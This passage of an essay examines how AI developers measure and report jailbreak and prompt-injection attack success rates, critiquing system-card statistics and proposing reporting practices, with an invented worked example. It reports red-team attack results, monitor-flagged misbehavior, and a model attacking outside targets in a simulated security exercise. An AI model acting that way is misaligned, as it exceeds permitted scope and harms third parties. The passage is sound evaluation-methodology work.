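4. It uses reinforcement learning, with rewards from another model that can read the rules.

OpenAI wrote that this training "enables strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", but its announcement gives no rates for those scenarios. The main chart compares o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on known jailbreaks and on harmless requests that look harmful. The error bars show one standard deviation, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide.

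o1 did better than GPT-4o, but the two models differ in more than their safety training. For example, o1 reasons before it answers. The helpful model from the first step would be a better baseline, because it can reason and has had no safety training. Running it and the finished model on the same unfamiliar requests would measure how much the training contributed.

Tests by other researchers give mixed results. In the past-tense experiment, o1-preview's ASR after 20 attempts was 78%, compared with 88% for GPT-4o, a difference that is not quite significant. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the rates were 50% and 65%, and the difference is just significant. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that o1's answers were often less specific, so the success rates may understate o1's improvement over GPT-4o.

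o1 also came with input filters, which blocked an average of 78% of the direct requests and 27% of the past-tense ones. Its low rates of 2% to 3% for direct requests therefore don't measure refusal training alone. The filters themselves were much less effective in the past tense, so part of the increase came from a safeguard outside the model.

The browser results are more favorable. The agent based on o1-preview complied with 13% of direct browser requests, compared with 74% for GPT-4o in the same software, a difference of 61 points (about 50 to 72). OpenAI's newer training could have carried over better to agents, but the filters or o1's other differences from GPT-4o could also explain the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

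### What GPT-6 Astra's tests cover

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and revised the alignment section six days later. According to the change log, the revision clarifies how the tests measure generalization and which ones OpenAI built after training the model. It also includes a warning that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Readers should weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and signs that the model can detect when it is being tested.

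A model cannot have trained on a test built after its training ended, but it may have trained on similar material. These tests also measure whether Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its permitted tasks, whereas refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

The jailbreak tests are more relevant to refusals. OpenAI generated half of the prompts in each fixed test with a held-out attacker, an attack model that produced none of Astra's training data. If Astra refuses those prompts as often as the others, its robustness has carried over to an unfamiliar attacker.

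A pooled refusal rate only limits what the rate against the held-out attacker could be. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks. If half of them came from the held-out attacker, Astra refused at least 83% of that half, even if it refused everything in the other half. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% overall, so it could have refused anywhere from 18% to 100% of the held-out half. Separate rates for the two halves would show how well the robustness transferred and whether Astra improved on the unfamiliar prompts.

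The design of the comparison with Sol also favors Astra. OpenAI had instructed the attack models to break its earlier models, and it notes that those earlier models' lower refusal rates are expected. A new model with different but equally serious weaknesses would probably do better than Sol on these prompts. The 32.5-point improvement may overstate how much safer Astra is against attackers who adapt to it.

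A second test partly addresses this by letting the attackers respond to Astra's answers over several turns. For increasing values of *n*, OpenAI reports the share of cases in which the model withstands all *n* attempts, which is 100% minus ASR@*n*. OpenAI also held these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. Astra did better than earlier models, which OpenAI calls promising evidence of generalization. This is better evidence than the fixed prompts because the attackers and the conversations adapt. However, the test still compares whole models, so other improvements in Astra could have contributed.

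### Experiments that vary the training

Comparing versions of one model with different training avoids that problem. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with extra training documents about how AI systems behave. One version of the model received documents depicting aligned behavior, another received documents depicting misaligned behavior, and a third received none.

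The two sets of documents had different effects on tests close to the training material. On chat tests further from it, both versions scored above the one without extra documents by similar amounts. On agent tests, all three were indistinguishable. Without the misaligned version for comparison, the chat improvement would have looked like successful transfer of aligned behavior, but the content of the documents apparently made little difference to it.

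By contrast, OpenAI found in separate work on reinforcement learning that training a model to behave beneficially in one domain improved its alignment in unrelated domains and made it harder to steer toward bad behavior. The two results are compatible, since rewarding a model for what it does may generalize differently from training it on documents, but neither is direct evidence about refusals.

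The closest experiment on refusals in agent tasks is still the one in *Before Retrieval Begins*, where training on plain-text refusals also reduced harmful tool calls in three models. The reductions differed widely between the models, but each came from a single training run. Repeating the training several times for each model would show how much of the variation comes from the models and how much from chance.

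## What do developers report, and what should a report contain?

To check an attack success rate, readers need to know the number of requests, the number of attempts at each one, the settings and roughly how often the judge is wrong. The system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 give some of these details for most tests, but rarely all of them.

### What the system cards contain

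The table covers four tests from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and two from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. The last row is a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, whose results OpenAI includes in its card.

| Test | Requests or scenarios | Attempts at each | Uncertainty | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmful requests | Not stated | Not stated | ± values, type undefined | Not stated |
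| Anthropic, Claude Code | 61 | 10 | None | Not stated |
| Anthropic, coding prompt injection | 40 | 200 | None | Not stated |
| Anthropic, browser prompt injection | 110 | 10 | None | Not stated (software check) |
| OpenAI, fixed jailbreak prompts | Not stated | Not stated | 95% intervals | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 | None | Not stated |
| UK AI Security Institute, out-of-scope attacks | 499 and 500 runs | Not stated | Counts only | Not stated |

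Even a published margin can be hard to interpret if the report omits the number of requests. For harmful requests without a system prompt, Fable 5's margin again corresponds to about 26,000 independent responses, but Fable 5.1's margin of 0.73 points corresponds to only about 3,600, roughly a seventh as many. The test uses seven languages, so Anthropic may have started to treat all translations of a request as one cluster, which would be an improvement. It may instead have run far fewer requests. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, and Fable 5.1's margin on claude.ai still corresponds to about 28,000 responses.

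Anthropic now reports margins of error for its election test, which it did not do in July. Fable 5 scored 99.33% in July and now scores 100%. The newest model has the lowest score, 99.67% ± 0.66, which is consistent with one failure in 300 prompts. That range extends above 100%, the highest possible score. A Wilson interval for the same result would put the failure rate between 0.1% and 1.9%. Anthropic still marks the best score in each column, regardless of the margins of error.

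OpenAI announced refusal rates on cyber jailbreaks of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol without giving a sample size, interval or number of attempts. Its system card, published two days later, gave 95% intervals for the fixed jailbreak tests, but OpenAI's description of those tests still omits the number of prompts. Readers can estimate that number from an interval. For example, a margin of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points around 91.5% would imply about 480 independent prompts.

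The missing count hardly affects the conclusion that Astra did better on this set. Even with only 50 prompts per model, the interval for the difference would run from about 17 to 48 points. The count would matter much more if the two models' rates were close.

The UK institute's results are easier to check because they include counts. The institute tested whether Astra would attack outside targets, such as open-source software projects, during a simulated security exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. The Wilson intervals are 9.5% to 15.2% and 0.1% to 1.4%. These intervals are valid only if the runs are independent, and OpenAI doesn't state how many different scenarios the runs came from.

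Incomplete counts can still be useful. OpenAI simulated 54,218 past coding tasks with both Astra and Sol, and a monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If each model was flagged at most once per task, McNemar's statistic is at least (73 − 34)²/(73 + 34) = 14.2, because any tasks on which both models were flagged would make the denominator smaller. If the models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 times.

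Anthropic's card also reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had an ASR of 9.2% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, the lowest of any non-Claude model in the chart. Fable 5.1 had an ASR of 1.0%. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra on a nearly identical version of the benchmark. Neither company gives an interval, and Anthropic's version has only 37 scenarios, so the 0.7-point gap between Gemini and Astra is too small to rank them. The safeguards may also have differed, since OpenAI tested Astra with its own enabled.

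### The same model in two system cards

Results for the same model can change a lot from one card to the next. The table compares the attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's July card with those in the September card.

| Test | July | September | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests in Claude Code | 11.0% | 16.4% | Unspecified "evaluation updates" |
| Coding prompt injection, with thinking | 0.56% | 2.68% | An older model answered 57% of requests |
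| Computer-use prompt injection, without thinking | 0.39% | 3.57% | Corrected thinking setting, some answers from older models |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% | More scenarios and attacks, some answers from older models |

Comparing models across cards can therefore be misleading. Fable 5.1's rate in Claude Code is 9.7%, only 1.3 points below Opus 5's July rate but 6.7 points below Opus 5's September rate. The September comparison is better because Anthropic reran Opus 5 after updating the test.

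The older models appear because Anthropic now includes fallbacks in its prompt injection tests. When a safety classifier blocks a request to a newer model, an earlier one, usually Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. The tests therefore match what users experience, but the results are hard to attribute to one model. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the published attack success rate of 9.26% mostly describes Opus 4.8. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

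The September card also corrects an error that Gray Swan found in its earlier coding and computer-use tests. Runs labeled "without thinking" had used thinking for the Claude 5 models. Both sets of July figures for Opus 5 in those tests therefore came from runs with thinking, so their similarity doesn't show that thinking makes little difference. In the corrected computer-use test, 0.18% of attempts succeeded with thinking and 3.57% without it. The attacker breached one of 14 scenarios with thinking and four without. This suggests that thinking helps Opus 5 resist attacks, but 14 scenarios are too few to be sure.

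A report should give the settings recorded in the logs, not just those the tester intended to use. A dated list of corrections also helps. OpenAI has one at the top of its card, where it notes that a misconfigured test produced wrong health scores for Astra.

### When to retire a benchmark

In July, Anthropic said it had retired a prompt injection benchmark called Agent Red Teaming because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its prompt injection tests for the same reason. Astra has reached 99.99% on another OpenAI test, in which users try to override higher-priority instructions.

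When models score near the limit of a test, it can still show that an update has brought back an old weakness, but it can no longer rank the models. A near-perfect score is also poor evidence of how a model will handle new attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and its own September results support this. Gray Swan's usual attack tool succeeded in 2.68% of coding attempts against Opus 5 with thinking on. A new version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios.

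The stronger tool also reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Opus 5 had the lower rate with the old tool (2.68% against 9.26%) but the higher rate with the new one (90.93% against 56.87%). Fallbacks explain much of this, since every successful attack in Fable 5.1's test with the new tool came through the older model. The share of scenarios breached is already close to its maximum in the new test, because the attacker breached all 40 scenarios for Opus 5 and 38 for Fable 5.1.

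CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests must keep changing because real attackers keep finding new methods. But a comparison over time needs a test that stays the same. Developers can meet both needs by running the old and new tests on the same models when they switch, as Anthropic did with the two attack tools. Without this overlap, an apparent trend may come entirely from the change of test.

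New attacks can also bias comparisons, because models that competitors attacked while creating a benchmark usually do worse on it. The attacks often suit those models' weaknesses. In July, Anthropic included one such model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a warning that its results were not directly comparable. In September, it left such models out.

### Recommendations and their costs

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for anyone who wants to compare ASRs:

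1. Define what the test is meant to measure.
2. Choose estimands that are comparable and support the intended claim.
3. Check that complying with each request would really count as a success under that definition.
4. Report the judge's performance separately for each model and attack, and correct the rates if its errors differ significantly.

The first three mostly take careful thought, but they would still change common practice. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and omit its calculation from the published code.

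The fourth can be expensive. Even with a fairly good judge and tuned PPI, a margin of 5 points can take about 60 human labels for each combination of model and attack. A study of five models and eight attacks would therefore need about 2,400 labels. Anthropic's harmful-request test has 112 combinations of policy area and language, and checking them all would take about 6,700 labels for each model in each setting. A more practical plan is to check the combinations that the main claims depend on, plus a small random sample of the rest.

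NIST focuses more on statistical analysis. It warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. To address this, it proposes a hierarchical model, which it tested on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

Chouldechova and colleagues, by contrast, say they are mainly concerned with systematic errors in measurement, not chance variation. The two sets of advice are compatible, but a team with a limited budget may have to choose between them. If the judge's error rates might differ between settings, human labels should come first, because a better statistical model can't remove the resulting bias without data on it.

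Official guidance is still incomplete. NIST asked for comments on a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge." In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers asked NIST to cover the reliability of AI agents as well as their accuracy. Concern for reliability is also a reason to report several attempts per request in attack tests.

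The best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team tests, such as automated refusal tests. It also excludes tests of agents, though the network expects many of the guide's practices to apply to them. Developers therefore can't rely on this guide for how to report an attack success rate.

### What developers can publish safely

Developers have good reasons to keep successful attack prompts private. CAISI reports that some types of attack worked across many scenarios and models, and that attacks which beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. A prompt that rarely works on one model could therefore do more harm when used on others. Publishing a test also makes it easier for later models to train on it. OpenAI was worried about this kind of contamination, so it built a private set of 20 recent software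 vulnerabilities to test Astra's hacking ability. Transcripts from real users also raise privacy problems.

Counts carry much less risk. For each request, a developer could publish:

- an arbitrary ID, and another for the template or scenario it came from;
- a broad category and the language;
- the number of successes and attempts for each model in each setting.

This is enough to calculate paired differences, clustered standard errors and ASR@*k* without revealing the wording of the requests. If the requests come from a public list, the IDs should be new and random. Results for very small categories could still help attackers find a weak spot, so the developer might combine those categories or wait to publish them until it has fixed the problem. Broad categories should usually be safe to publish. Anthropic already names the areas where its models fail most often, such as illegal substances.

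Outsiders can't check the judge or the quality of the requests from counts alone, so a developer can give an independent evaluator restricted access to the transcripts. For example, CAISI is to receive data from the prompt injection competition, including the participants' attack strategies.

Developers should store every response and verdict even if they publish only totals. Chouldechova and colleagues found that flawed comparisons are often impossible to correct later without very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing data were not detailed enough.

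### An example report

The following minimal report compares two models in ordinary chat and on rephrased requests. All the data are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | A, version 2.1, and B, version 1.4 |
| Population | English requests for help with fraud |
| Requests | 200, from 200 separate scenarios, each with a chat version and a rephrased version |
| Attempts | 10 for each model, request and version, with no early stopping |
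| Decoding | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, thinking off |
| System prompt and other safeguards | None |
| Success | The response gives usable help with the fraud |
| Judge | One language model, with the same criteria in both settings |
| Excluded responses | None |
| Main comparisons, chosen in advance | B minus A with one attempt in each setting, and the change in that difference |

The next table groups requests with identical results. The last four columns show the number of successes in ten attempts.

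| Requests | A, chat | B, chat | A, rephrased | B, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Applying the unbiased estimator to each request and averaging the results gives the ASR curves.

| Attempts (*k*) | A, chat | B, chat | A, rephrased | B, rephrased |
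|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 6.2% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 6.2% | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 9.7% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% |

With one attempt, B's rate is 0.2 points higher than A's in chat (paired 95% interval −0.9 to 1.3) and 4.8 points higher after rephrasing (3.0 to 6.6). Rephrasing therefore raises B's rate by 4.6 points more than A's (2.6 to 6.6). These intervals treat each request as one observation.

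With ten attempts, B's rate after rephrasing is only 2.0 points higher (−2.4 to 6.4). The data don't show which model would resist a persistent attacker better.

For each model in each setting, people checked the judge by reading 60 randomly chosen responses it had counted as successes and 200 it had counted as failures.

| Result of the check | A, chat | B, chat | A, rephrased | B, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
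| Counted successes that were real | 57 of 60 | 57 of 60 | 55 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Counted failures that were really successes | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| Corrected single-attempt ASR | 3.9% | 4.1% | 6.2% | 9.8% |

Let *r* be the share of checked successes that were real, and *f* the share of checked failures that were really successes. The corrected rate is

$$\hat\alpha = \text{ASR}\cdot r + (1-\text{ASR})\cdot f.$$

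After correction, the difference on rephrased requests falls from 4.8 to 3.6 points. The interval, including uncertainty from the human check, is roughly 1 to 6 points. The check required 1,040 labels, or about 35 hours of work at two minutes per label.

These results support the claim that B is more likely than A to help with a rephrased fraud request on a single attempt under these settings. They don't show how much of either model's refusal training transferred, because the test didn't include versions of the models without that training.
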